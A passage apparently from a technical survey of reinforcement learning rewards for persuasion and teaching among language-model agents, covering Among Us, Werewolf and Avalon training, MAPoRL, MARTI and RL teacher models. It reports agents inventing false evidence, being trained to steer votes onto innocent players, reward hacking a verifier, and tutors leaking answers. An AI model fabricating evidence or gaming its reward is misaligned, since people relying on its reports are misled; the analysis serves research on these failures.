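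The guarantee therefore fails even if γ is 1 and the final potential is zero. Rewarding every crewmate for every change would restore the guarantee, but each would again receive credit for messages it didn't write. The random order gives crewmates little opportunity to wait in Among Us, although one could still hold back its evidence until its second turn.

### What each part of the training added

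Sarkar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of RWKV, a recurrent language model. They compared the methods against a fixed imposter in a setting with four rooms, five players and four tasks for each crewmate. Without training, this model and a 7-billion-parameter version each won less than 20% of their games.

Plain reinforcement learning, with rewards for winning and completing tasks, raised the win rate well above that but didn't teach the model to identify imposters. Even when training started from a model that had already learned to listen, the model soon gave every player an equal chance of being the imposter. Training on the listening loss alone raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy at naming the imposter from 20% to 62%. Adding the listening loss to reinforcement learning greatly increased wins, and the speaking reward increased them a little more. The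 full method won about twice as often as plain reinforcement learning.

Most of the improvement therefore came from listening. Crewmates without the speaking reward already sent coherent messages and often shared their suspicions, so they had less to learn from it. Some of the small gain from adding the speaking reward could also come from listening, because the researchers gave the listening loss a weight of 3.0 in the full method and only 0.1 in the version without the speaking reward. They chose these weights for stability.

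A simple trick may also be enough to beat a fixed imposter. The researchers therefore trained crewmates and imposters in turn, each against the other's latest version. The crew's win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the training run. The imposters learned to accuse innocent players in the same style as the crewmates. Crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes helped the imposter.

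### Silence and broken English

When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes sent only blank lines, which left the imposter as the only player to speak, and then voted out whoever had spoken. They also learned to wait in the starting room, where they would either witness the murder or see who left. These strategies won almost every game in the first round of training, but they would fail if the imposter knew about them or if a crewmate didn't.

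The speaking reward does not stop the crew from adopting a convention in which a blank message clears its sender. If a listener suspects three players equally, clearing one of them raises its belief in the true imposter from 1/3 to 1/2, and the silent crewmate is rewarded for that increase. The researchers therefore trained one crewmate only to listen and then froze it. Because it never learned the convention, the others had to communicate in a way it could understand.

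To keep the discussion in English, the training includes a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. When the penalty was too weak, the models produced random tokens within a few rounds and stopped improving. They also began to put the tokens for game actions into their messages, because training had made those tokens more likely everywhere. Sarkar and colleagues corrected this by adding a loss that trained the model to predict its next observation. As a side effect, the crewmates' messages came to resemble the game's own reports of what players see. This resemblance helps listeners understand true reports, but it may also have made false ones look genuine.

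### Invented evidence for true conclusions

The trained crewmates often accused the imposter by name or offered evidence, such as a claim that a player was leaving the room where the body was. Sarkar and colleagues found that crewmates often made up evidence to convince the others to eject the imposter.

In one of the paper's sample games, Red is the imposter, and Yellow finds Purple's body in room (2,0). Green first says it doesn't know who the killer is. On its second turn, it says that Red killed Blue and that the body is in room (1,0). Both the victim and the room are wrong. Blue, who is still alive, speaks next and agrees that Red is the imposter without correcting Green. The crew votes Red out and wins.

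Green's claim is a real case of message 3, the invented evidence for A. The speaking reward depends on whether listeners move toward the right conclusion, not on whether the reasons are true. Green could not be sure that Red was guilty, but it didn't need to be. Suppose a speaker in the example discussion picks an option and invents evidence that works as well as message 3. Its reward is 0.5 if the option is right and −0.17 if it is wrong, so it gains on average whenever the option has more than a 1/4 chance of being right. The listeners started with that same probability, so lying raises the speaker's expected reward whenever its suspicion is better than a blind guess. A reward based on surprisal would score each listener's response at +1 bit or −0.58 bits and raise the threshold to about 37%. This would discourage the wildest guesses but still reward invented evidence.

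Training the listeners doesn't solve the problem either, because the listening loss rewards them for identifying the imposter, not for checking the reasons behind an accusation. If crewmates usually accuse the right player, an accusation is useful evidence even when its details are false. A listener that rejected Green's accusation because Blue was alive would have been less accurate about Red.

Other language models also respond strongly to bare accusations. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, gave 40 open-weight model configurations 1,224 messages from Werewolf games and asked how each message changed their suspicions. On a scale from −3 to +3, a villager's direct accusation raised suspicion of its target by 0.98 on average, compared with 0.49 for a more tentative message. A wolf's direct accusation raised it by 0.74. When the models already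 trusted the accuser, the accuser's role made almost no difference (0.94 for villagers and 0.96 for wolves). When models with at least 30 billion parameters already distrusted a wolf, its accusations slightly lowered their suspicion of the target. With listeners like these, a belief-change reward would be higher for a direct accusation than for a more tentative message.

Sarkar and colleagues could not tell whether the false evidence came from a small model's poor memory or would persist in larger models. Better memory would remove accidental errors but not the incentive to invent evidence. The researchers consider such false evidence potentially dangerous outside the game. In Among Us, a false reason for a correct vote does not hurt the crew, but people who rely on an agent's report may act on its reasons as well as its conclusion. Some later systems do not reward evidence that the speaker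 never had.

### Separate rewards for reading and influencing others

The speaking reward depends on listeners who can interpret a message, and a speaker with poor judgement may persuade them of the wrong thing. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* therefore separates social reading (working out hidden roles) from social influence (changing what other players do). The researchers used GRPO to train open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They used two games, Werewolf and Avalon. In Avalon, a good majority and a hidden evil minority vote on which players to send on missions. If the evil side fails to win through the missions, its Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin, a player on the good side.

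Rewarding only the final result worked poorly. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 at one point but ended at 0.38, and in Avalon it rose only from 0.23 to 0.39. The clearest exception was Avalon's Assassin, whose result depends heavily on identifying Merlin. The model improved steadily in this role. It learned to infer other players' roles but not to contribute to the discussion, where it gave short replies of agreement until it had to name Merlin.

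For the reading reward, an agent records its private beliefs, such as which players it suspects, and the game program scores them against the true roles. This reward produced more consistent gains. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 55% to 78% accuracy in identifying players' allegiances in Avalon, and from 46% to 65% in identifying the wolves in Werewolf.

The researchers tested influence on players whose weights stayed fixed. In one task, the trained agent knew the werewolf's identity and was on its side. The agent chose an innocent player and earned reward when the others voted for that player instead of the werewolf. The share of votes for the chosen player rose in all five models, by 2.1% to 28.7%. This is direct evidence that rewarding influence can teach a language model to mislead.

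Counting final votes can also reward a speaker for votes it didn't change. In the example discussion, both listeners answer B before anyone speaks, so an agent that wants them to choose B would get the full reward even if it said nothing. A second task, in Avalon, reduced this problem by having the other players vote both before and after they read the agent's message. The group's decision matched the agent's aim more often after training, by 10.6% to 21.3% depending on the model.

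An experiment without training tested whether influencing other players depends on reading them. The researchers told models on the good side in Werewolf to record their beliefs about roles (reading), to plan their effect on others (influence), to do both, or to do neither. Qwen3-4B won 21% of games with neither instruction, 30% with reading alone, 12% with influence alone and 34% with both. The other four models did slightly or moderately better with influence alone than with neither, and all five did best with both.

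The researchers then trained all the players on one side together. The combined reward added scores for reading, influence and helpful game events, and subtracted penalties for badly formatted output and for illegally revealing private information. It did not include winning. For the good side in Werewolf, the influence score was truth-anchored because it counted only moves toward voting out a real wolf.

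The good side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf and from about 10% to at least 95% with nine players. In Avalon, the trained side's win rate rose from almost zero to between 65% and 75%. The nine-player Werewolf team also won between 72% and 96% of its games against each of nine models playing as the wolves.

However, the same trained model controlled every player on the good side, in both training and testing. Sarkar and colleagues saw crewmates develop private conventions and win almost every game with this arrangement. Testing against different wolves doesn't reveal such a convention, because unfamiliar wolves would not know it either. A test with an unfamiliar teammate would be more informative.

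Blind ratings of complete games are somewhat reassuring. The average score for overall value rose from 1.43 to 2.52 out of 5, and the score for the quality of the players' reading rose from 1.35 to 2.25. The paper describes the raters as people but treats a Qwen model as an evaluator in one of its checks, so it is unclear how many of the ratings came from people.

The combined reward also does not solve the problem of invented evidence. It scores what agents privately believe and how others act, but not whether their public claims are true. A villager could correctly identify a wolf, invent a reason as Green did, and earn both the reading and the influence reward. The researchers warn that rewarding persuasion can increase an agent's influence without making the resulting beliefs more accurate.

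## MAPoRL: rewarding correction and persuasion in group discussion

In Among Us, a speaker may have seen something its listeners missed, but in many discussions between language models, every agent reads the same question and the agents differ only in how they reason about it. In *MAPoRL2*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained small models for this second kind of discussion, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and ANLI, in which a model judges how a statement relates to a passage. Each agent earned reward for its own answer and for the answers the group gave afterwards, with optional bonuses for correcting mistakes and persuading others. The paper appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025 as *MAPoRL*, short for multi-agent post-co-training for collaborative LLMs with reinforcement learning.

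### From answers to updates

Each agent first answers the question alone. In every later turn, it reads all the answers so far, including its own, and writes a new one. The agents write at the same time, so none of them sees the others' latest answers until the next turn. After the last turn, a majority vote decides the group's answer.

The scores come from a learned verifier, which takes a question and a solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is right. Park and colleagues trained it on 7,463 problems from GSM8K and 10,000 from ANLI. They trained the agents on 12,800 other problems for each task so that the agents would not overfit to the verifier. The verifier classified about 91% to 92% of answers correctly. They also describe cases of reward hacking, in which agents raise their scores without improving their answers, and the changes they made to prevent it.

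The agents learn through proximal policy optimisation (PPO). GRPO compares several responses to one prompt, while PPO trains a second network to predict the reward from the question and everything the agent has read and written so far. PPO makes the agent's tokens more likely when the actual reward is higher than predicted and less likely when it is lower. It also limits the size of each update, and a penalty keeps the agents close to the original model. Each agent has separate weights for each turn, so it writes its first answer with one set and revises it with another.

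### A share in the group's later answers

Park and colleagues call their main reward the influence-aware verification reward. If V is the verifier's score, an agent earns

reward = [V(own answer) + γ × (average V of all agents next turn) + γ² × (average V the turn after) + …] ÷ [1 + γ + γ² + …]

The sums stop at the last turn. As before, γ is the discount factor. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

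Suppose the example discussion has one turn left, γ is 1, the verifier is perfect and the speaker doesn't change its own answer. If the speaker sends message 1, the true evidence for A, its own answer scores 1. All three agents answer A in the next turn, so their average score is also 1 and the reward is (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1. Message 2, the misleading case for B, earns 0. A speaker that gave the right answer but convinced nobody would earn (1 + 1/3) ÷ 2 = 2/3. The speaker's own answers therefore account for two thirds of the maximum reward, and persuading both listeners accounts for the other third.

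The reward depends on the verifier's estimate of correctness, whatever the speaker argues for. But it doesn't compare the listeners' answers before and after the message, whereas the speaking reward in Among Us does compare their beliefs. If both listeners were going to answer A anyway, the speaker would still earn the full reward of 1. PPO's prediction of the reward removes part of this unearned credit, because it will be high when the earlier answers are mostly right. The prediction can't account for what other agents are writing in the same turn, so when two agents speak at once and one of them convinces the group, both get credit. Methods that compare the discussion with and without one message can separate the two contributions.

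Message 3, the invented evidence for A, gets the same reward as message 1 if the verifier is perfect. In practice, the verifier processes the reasoning as well as the answer, so it might give an obvious fabrication a lower score. But it is trained to predict whether the final answer is right, which doesn't encourage it to penalise false steps that usually lead to right answers.

### Bonuses for revising and for persuading

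Park and colleagues added four optional bonuses to this reward, each with a matching penalty. The α bonuses apply when an agent changes its own answer, and their size depends on whether the majority of the other agents was right beforehand. The β bonuses apply when the majority changes its answer, and their size depends on whether the speaker was right beforehand.

| Change from one turn to the next | If the majority was right | If the majority was wrong |
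|---|---|---|
| Agent's own answer: wrong to right | +α₁ | +α₀ |
| Agent's own answer: right to wrong | −α₁ | −α₀ |

| Change from one turn to the next | If the speaker was right | If the speaker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's answer: wrong to right | +β₁ | +β₀ |
| Majority's answer: right to wrong | −β₁ | −β₀ |

α₁ encourages agents to accept a correct majority view, and α₀ encourages them to find the right answer when most of the group is wrong. β₁ rewards persuading others of a right answer. Park and colleagues intended β₀ to encourage wrong answers from which the others can work out the right one, such as an answer with a sound method but an arithmetic slip.

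In the example discussion, both listeners answer B before the speaker sends anything. Messages 1 and 3 move them to A, which is also the speaker's answer, so each message earns β₁. Message 2 earns nothing because the majority was already wrong and stays wrong. It also makes both listeners much more confident in B, which the Among Us reward penalized by 0.17, but MAPoRL's bonuses depend only on whether answers change. If the listeners had started at A and message 2 had moved them to B, the speaker would have lost β₀.

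The β terms don't depend on whether the speaker caused the change. Suppose one agent sends message 2 while another sends message 1, and both listeners switch to A. The agent that argued for B earns β₀, although its message made the switch less likely. An agent that gave the right answer loses β₁ if another agent persuades the majority to abandon it. When β₀ is larger than β₁ and the majority corrects itself, an agent that was wrong earns a larger bonus than one that was right.

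### The argument for training agents together

Park and colleagues argue that a model cannot learn to collaborate if it is trained without its partners, because its best behaviour depends on whether they collaborate too. They support this with a simplified game. In each turn, two agents each choose either to collaborate, by offering an exploratory idea or partial solution, or to act independently, using a conventional approach. At first, an agent earns R_col for collaborating and a higher reward, R_ind, for acting independently. Once the agents have made enough collaborative contributions between them, both earn a still higher reward, R_syn, in later turns.

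With two turns, the researchers find that an agent should collaborate if its partner does so with a probability π that satisfies

π × (R_syn − R_ind) ≥ R_ind − R_col

The left side is the expected benefit of reaching the higher reward, and the right side is the immediate loss from collaborating. The paper sets the threshold at one collaborative contribution, but this formula fits a game in which both agents must collaborate in the first turn. With a threshold of one, each agent would prefer to let the other collaborate.

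Suppose R_col is 0.3, R_ind is 0.5 and R_syn is 1. The agent's total over the two turns is then:

| | Partner collaborates first | Partner acts independently first |
|---|---|---|
| Agent collaborates first | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Agent acts independently first | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

The agents do best if they both collaborate. But with a partner that collaborates 30% of the time, an agent earns 0.95 on average by collaborating and 1.0 by acting independently, so an agent that trains with this partner learns not to collaborate.

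When both agents learn, the game has two stable outcomes, one in which both collaborate and one in which neither does. The researchers add a small reward for keeping choices random and then shrink it toward zero. Their proof shows that the agents settle on collaboration if

R_syn > 3R_ind − 2R_col

which is 0.9 in this example. (The main text of the paper prints this condition with R_ind and R_col exchanged.) The same condition decides whether a single learner should collaborate with a partner that does so exactly half the time, as setting π to 1/2 in the first formula confirms. In the two-turn game, then, training both agents helps only if the alternative is a partner that collaborates less than half the time.

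The advantage of joint training is clearer in longer games. Over 10 or 20 turns, an agent trained with a fixed partner mostly avoided collaborating, even when the partner collaborated 50%, 60% or 70% of the time. Two agents that adapted to each other collaborated much more. One likely reason is that the fixed partner contributes toward the threshold whatever the agent does, so the agent can wait for the partner to reach it.

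A frozen language model's next answer, unlike this fixed partner's, depends on what it reads, so the game doesn't establish that training with frozen listeners fails. None of the paper's five experiments with language models trains one agent with frozen partners. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that joint training is necessary. It trains a single model on its own disagreements. The model answers a question eight times, the trainer puts two of the answers into a prompt as a short conversation, and the model answers again. Every answer in both rounds earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, with no reward for its effect on the next answer.

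Liu and colleagues report that models with 3 to 8 billion parameters did better in five-agent debates after this training than after ordinary reinforcement learning, and also did better alone. They argue that the training helps because it teaches agents to judge the arguments they read. Without that ability, wrong answers spread as easily as right ones, so debate leaves an agent's expected belief in the right answer unchanged. Judging arguments is a listener's skill, and listening also accounted for most of the improvement in Among Us.

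### Accuracy over three turns

For their main test, Park and colleagues trained two copies of Phi-3-mini (3.4 billion parameters) in three-turn discussions, then tested groups of three. They trained only the responses in the second and third turns, to improve the discussion rather than the first answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after each turn.

| Test | Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
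|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| GSM8K | Trained on GSM8K | 67.7 | 79.7 | 80.9 |
| GSM8K | Trained on ANLI | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| ANLI | Untrained | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| ANLI | Trained on ANLI | 48.2 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| ANLI | Trained on GSM8K | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

Untrained groups' accuracy barely improved in the second turn and fell in the third, even though they could write up to 600 tokens per answer, twice the trained models' limit on GSM8K. In the third turn, they changed 9.9% of answers from right to wrong and only 4.9% from wrong to right. Trained groups gained 12 percentage points on GSM8K in the second turn and about one more in the third. The largest change was in how often agents gave up right answers, which fell in the second turn from 9.1% of answers without training to 2.3% with it. Corrections rose from 10.2% to 14.3%.

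The training also carried over between tasks. A group trained on ANLI, which contains no mathematics, reached a third-turn accuracy of 0.720 on GSM8K, compared with 0.640 for the untrained group. About half of this gap comes from the untrained group's decline from 0.688 in the second turn. Training on GSM8K also raised third-turn accuracy on ANLI from 0.468 to 0.507.

To check whether the models had simply become better at mathematics, the researchers gave them only the question, with no discussion to read. On GSM8K, the untrained model scored 0.609, the model trained for the second turn 0.604 and the model trained for the third turn 0.611. On ANLI, the scores were 0.451, 0.458 and 0.453. The training therefore didn't make the models better at answering from scratch, and whatever they learned helps only when they have earlier answers to read.

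But those earlier answers include the agent's own. A model that had only learned to recheck its work would also improve over the turns, do no better without a discussion, and carry the habit to a new task. Ruling this out would require a test in which the trained models revise their answers without seeing anyone else's. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) made this comparison with untrained models. On a hard version of the GSM problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.6% with a single attempt, 58.8% after debate and 61.0% after correcting itself in isolation. A control that used noise scored 63.2%. The extra rounds more than doubled accuracy, but reading other agents' arguments did not raise it further.

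The prompts in MAPoRL raise another doubt because they show each agent the verifier's scores for its own and its peers' answers. An agent could learn to adopt the highest-scoring answer, which would work well with a verifier that is right more than 90% of the time. This strategy would also transfer between tasks, as long as the scores were available. The rise in accuracy is therefore good evidence that the agents learned to use the information in their prompts, but weak evidence that they learned to persuade one another or to weigh arguments.

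Park and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples. They generated 12,800 discussions with untrained models, discarded those that ended in a wrong majority answer, and kept the 1,280 with the highest verifier scores. After training on these, the model's accuracy on GSM8K was 0.578 in the second turn and 0.525 in the third, about 11 points below the untrained model in both. Selecting whole discussions by their result, like using an outcome reward, keeps messages that contributed nothing along with useful ones. Many of the selected groups may also have been right from the start, leaving few corrections to imitate. The experiment tested only one simple version of the method, however, and the researchers cite two other teams that improved groups of models by repeating supervised fine-tuning with specially constructed examples.

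In a smaller experiment with two agents and two turns, MAPoRL paired Phi-3 with Qwen2.5-3B and with Llama-3-8B, and found that mixed pairs could also benefit from training together.

### Recomputing the effect of the bonuses

We can't tell from the main results whether the persuasion bonuses matter, because the agents also earned the verifier reward. Park and colleagues tested each bonus separately in two-turn discussions, setting it to 2 (twice the largest possible verifier reward) and the others to zero. They concluded that rewarding agents for persuading others of right answers did not help (a change of −1.32%), while rewarding useful wrong answers did (+17.2%).

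These two percentages come from the wrong columns. The measure for β₁ is the share of cases in which the speaker was right and the majority became right, minus the share in which the speaker was right and the majority became wrong. The measure for β₀ is the same difference for wrong speakers. The results table swaps the headings of the two measures, and the text repeats the mistake. So −1.32% is the effect of β₁ on the measure for β₀, and 17.2% is the effect of β₀ on the measure for β₁. One entry also has a misplaced decimal point. It is printed as 0.0686, but only 0.00686 gives the difference reported in the paper. A July 2025 revision of the preprint, labelled as the conference version, contains the same errors. The table below gives the corrected figures.

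| Share of cases | No bonus | β₁ = 2 | β₀ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker right, majority becomes right | 0.0221 | 0.0230 | 0.0188 |
| Speaker right, majority becomes wrong | 0.0070 | 0.0069 | 0.0011 |
| **Measure for β₁ (difference)** | 0.0151 | 0.0161 | 0.0177 |
| Speaker wrong, majority becomes right | 0.0226 | 0.0231 | 0.0161 |
| Speaker wrong, majority becomes wrong | 0.0453 | 0.0461 | 0.0360 |
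| **Measure for β₀ (difference)** | −0.0227 | −0.0230 | −0.0199 |

Each bonus moved its own measure in the intended direction. The β₁ bonus raised its measure from 0.0151 to 0.0161, a gain of about 7%, although the paper reports a small loss. The β₀ bonus raised its measure from −0.0227 to −0.0199, about 12% closer to zero.

However, β₀ did not increase the number of useful wrong answers. Cases in which the speaker was wrong and the majority became right fell from 2.26% to 1.61%. The measure improved only because changes from a right majority to a wrong one fell by more. With β₀ set to 2, the majority changed its answer less often in every situation, and the overall rate was 7.2%, compared with 9.7% without a bonus. This may be because β₀ acted mostly as a penalty for giving wrong answers to groups that were already right. Without a bonus, when the speaker was wrong, the majority was twice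 as likely to change from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

The α results have a similar pattern. The headings are swapped here too, but this time the text uses the correct columns. Setting α₁ to 2 raised its measure by 9.5%, from 0.1757 to 0.1924. The gain came from agents abandoning a right answer that the majority shared about half as often (2.7% of cases, down from 5.3%). They adopted the majority's right answer slightly less often (21.9%, down from 22.9%). For α₀, the paper reports a gain of 2.57%, but this depends on a subtraction error. The baseline should be 0.0681, not 0.0661, which turns the gain into a loss of 0.4%.

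Most of these differences are too small to interpret. If the figures for β₁ came from the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, each counted once, its improvement of 0.0010 would amount to about one problem, and the standard error of the measure would be about 0.005. The improvement for β₀ would be fewer than four problems, also well within sampling error. Sampling error is a less likely explanation for the overall fall in majority changes under β₀ and the fall in abandoned right answers under α₁, which are larger, although another training run could still give a different result. The α and β tables are also hard to reconcile, because without any bonus, individual agents appear to improve by 24 percentage points between the turns while the majority gets slightly worse.

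When the researchers set all four bonuses to 1 or 2 in the three-turn discussions, they found a "relatively modest" gain over the verifier reward alone. They also caution that larger models may behave differently from the 3-to-8-billion-parameter models they used. MAPoRL is good evidence that reinforcement learning can stop small models from talking each other out of right answers, but it doesn't settle whether a bonus for persuasion adds anything.

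A later system borrowed the idea of such bonuses but left out the influence on peers. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MARTI*, compare each agent's current score R, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with its average score Q in earlier turns. In one version of their reward, the agent earns

reward = R + α × (R − Q)

With α set to 1, an agent that corrects a wrong first answer earns 2, one that stays right earns 1, and one that abandons a right answer earns −1. The extra term therefore resembles MAPoRL's α bonuses, but there is no equivalent of β. In debates between two copies of Qwen2.5-3B, training with bonuses of this kind led to an average score of 45.6 on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.6 without them. A single model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 37.6 with one answer per question, so the extra computation for debate was worthwhile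 only with the bonuses. Zhang and colleagues also compared methods that generate the same number of answers. With Llama-3.2-3B, trained debate averaged 32.1, and a majority vote over four answers from a model trained alone averaged 30.0. Before training, the vote averaged 20.4 and debate 19.5.

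## Teachers rewarded for what a student model understands

In MAPoRL, no agent knows the right answer when it writes, so an agent that persuades the group may be mistaken. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) avoids this problem by giving a teacher model both the question and its solution. The teacher writes an explanation connecting the two and earns reward when the explanation leads a student model to assign the solution a high probability. The reward is tied to the correct solution, but the teacher can still raise the student's confidence without teaching it anything, most simply by repeating the answer.

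The purpose is distillation, in which one model trains on text that another model wrote. The usual teacher is a large model trained to solve hard problems through reinforcement learning. That training works only if the model can already solve some of them. Explaining a known solution is easier, and every explanation gets a graded score, so a small model can learn to do it.

### Choosing what to show a student

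The idea of rewarding a teacher for the student's beliefs comes from research on human teaching. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, describe a model by Shafto and Goodman in which a teacher favours the examples most likely to lead the student to the right concept:

P_teacher(example | concept) ∝ P_student(concept | example)ᵏ

A larger k makes the teacher concentrate more on the best examples. Milli and her co-authors applied the idea to neural networks. When they trained a teacher and a student together, the pair developed codes that people could not interpret. They then trained the student on random examples, froze it, and trained the teacher to teach it. This teacher conveyed a rectangle by choosing two points near opposite corners, as human teachers tend to do. Sarkar and colleagues froze a listener in Among Us for much the same reason.

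Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, used prompts instead of training. Their teacher predicted whether a student would answer correctly with and without help, and explained the problems where the predicted gain was largest. On GSM8K it gave the student only the first step of its reasoning, because the full reasoning would have revealed the answer. When the researchers made the teacher give deliberately misleading explanations, the students' accuracy fell to chance.

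### A score for the solution and a penalty for the explanation

To calculate the first part of Cetin and colleagues' reward, the trainer gives the student the question and the explanation, then reads off the probability it assigns to each token of the correct solution:

first term = average log p(solution token) + α × lowest log p(solution token)

The lowest value keeps the teacher from neglecting one hard step in a long solution. Its weight, α, is only 0.01.

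In the example discussion, the solution is the single letter A. Without the small α term, message 1 (true evidence for A) and message 3 (invented evidence for A) both score log₂(1/2) = −1 per listener, and message 2 (the misleading case for B) scores log₂(1/6) ≈ −2.58. This score measures belief after the message, not the change in belief. The distinction makes no difference under GRPO, because GRPO compares explanations of the same question and the student's starting belief cancels out.

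The second part penalises steps to which the student would assign low probability without the solution. At each token of the explanation, the trainer compares the teacher's distribution, conditioned on the question, the solution and the explanation so far, with the student's, which is conditioned on the same text without the solution.

second term = average D_KL(teacher ‖ student) + α × highest D_KL(teacher ‖ student)

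reward = first term − λ × second term

Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3.

Suppose eight people all shake hands with one another once, and the question is how many handshakes there are. The solution, 28, is one token. One explanation is just "The answer is 28." The other is that each person shakes seven hands, but 8 × 7 counts every handshake twice.

The teacher writes 28 in the first explanation with probability 1, but a student that has seen only the question might give it a probability of 1/64 at that point. The divergence is then log₂ 64 = 6 bits. If the other three tokens have zero divergence, the average is 1.5 bits. The second explanation consists of steps that the student could have generated itself, so its tokens might average 0.2 bits, with a maximum of 1 bit.

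| | States the answer | Reasons toward it |
|---|---|---|
| Student's probability of the solution | 15/16 | 3/4 |
| First term | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Second term | 1.56 | 0.21 |
| Reward | −4.77 | −1.05 |

The first term alone favours stating the answer, and the penalty reverses the ranking. Adding the result, 28, to the end of the second explanation would increase the penalty only slightly, because the student would already expect it.

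A leak inside a long explanation is harder to deter. If 28 appeared unexpectedly among 99 tokens that averaged 0.2 bits, the reward would be −1.05, the same as for the reasoned explanation. This problem matters less when solutions are worked out in full, as many in the training data are, because revealing one number makes only a few of their tokens more likely.

### Students that learn from copied solutions

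Cetin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a teacher on about 17,000 math and coding problems. Another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was the student that determined the reward. After training, the teacher wrote an explanation for each problem, and the researchers fine-tuned new students on these explanations. The new students then had to solve unfamiliar problems without help, which is a stricter test than predicting a solution after reading its explanation.

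The table gives the students' average score on three benchmarks: AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), MATH500 and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). All the students started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Source of the explanations | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, edited by another model | 46.6 |
| Teacher with the full reward | 49.5 |
| Teacher without the lowest and highest values | 47.4 |
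| Teacher without the plausibility penalty | 34.1 |

Without the penalty, the reward for making the correct solution more likely led the teacher to copy that solution and present it as an explanation. Students trained on these copies did worse than the untrained student. Removing the lowest and highest values was less damaging, but it made the explanations almost twice as long as DeepSeek-R1's, with many repeated steps.

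The full reward also predicted well which explanations would help. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had the teacher write 16 explanations for each problem, ranked them by reward and trained a separate student on each rank. Students' scores followed the ranking, with a correlation above 0.89. The top-ranked explanations alone produced 90% of the improvement that students got from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Much of the benefit therefore comes from choosing among existing explanations, and reinforcement learning adds the rest.

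### A small teacher against a large one

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, almost a hundred times as many as the teacher. Even so, students of two sizes had better average scores when they trained on the small teacher's explanations than on DeepSeek-R1's, whether they used the full set or 1,000 problems.

| Student and number of problems | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | Small teacher's explanations |
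|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 1,000 problems | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, 17,000 problems | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32 billion parameters, 1,000 problems | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| 32 billion parameters, 17,000 problems | 71.5 | 73.2 |

The margins on the full set are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and each student answered each problem once, so the small teacher's 3.3-point lead there amounts to one problem. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the smaller student did slightly worse with the small teacher's explanations (34.6 against 36.1). The small teacher also benefited from the large one, because both it and the student that determined its reward were first trained on reasoning derived from DeepSeek-R1. The results support using a small model to explain known solutions, but they don't support doing without large models altogether.

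Students first trained on the explanations also did better after ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers. They averaged 50.5, compared with 48.3 for students first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 40.8 for students with no such preparation.

Cetin and colleagues tested whether the teacher's skill at explaining transferred to the countdown task, in which a model combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The teacher had not trained on this task, but students that learned from its countdown explanations outperformed a model trained directly on countdown with reinforcement learning, which scored 50.8. The comparison is uneven, though, because the teacher received a solution to every training problem, whereas direct reinforcement learning used only a score for each attempt.

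### How knowing the solution changes an explanation

A model writes differently when it can see the solution than when it has to find it. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. When the prompt included a full solution, the model's average response shrank from 13,054 tokens to 1,873, and words that often signal doubt or checking, such as "wait" and "perhaps", fell from 182.5 per response to 8.8.

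They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its correct responses of each kind. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8 to 51.0 after training on responses written without the solution, and to 20.2 after training on those written with it. A correct explanation can therefore be a poor one to learn from, because the student imitates a confidence that depended on seeing the solution.

The plausibility penalty counters this by keeping the teacher's output close to what an uninformed student might write. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda et al., 2026) uses a similar penalty for agents that operate software tools. Its teacher and student share one set of weights, and only the teacher sees a record of a stronger model's successful actions. *E²-OPSD* (2026) withholds the solution from the teacher and shows it a similar solved problem instead, so the teacher can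 borrow the strategy but must still work out the answer.

### Tutors that give the answer away

Answer leakage also occurs in conversations. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) rewarded a tutor model with 7 billion parameters for how often a frozen student model solved a problem after discussing it with the tutor. The student's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points, but the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3% before training.

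The researchers then subtracted a penalty whenever judge models rejected the tutoring. At a penalty of 1.5, leaks fell to 5.4% and the student's gain fell to 21.2 points. Smaller penalties mostly gave results in between, though not in strict order. The reward and the penalty conflict here because the student is tested on the same problem with the tutor's messages still in view.

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) instead test the student on a new problem with the same structure. The trainer hides the tutor's messages during this test, so the student sees only its own earlier messages. The tutor should therefore gain no extra reward by stating the answer. If a judge model finds that the tutor made a false statement or gave away the solution, they withhold the reward and impose a fixed penalty.

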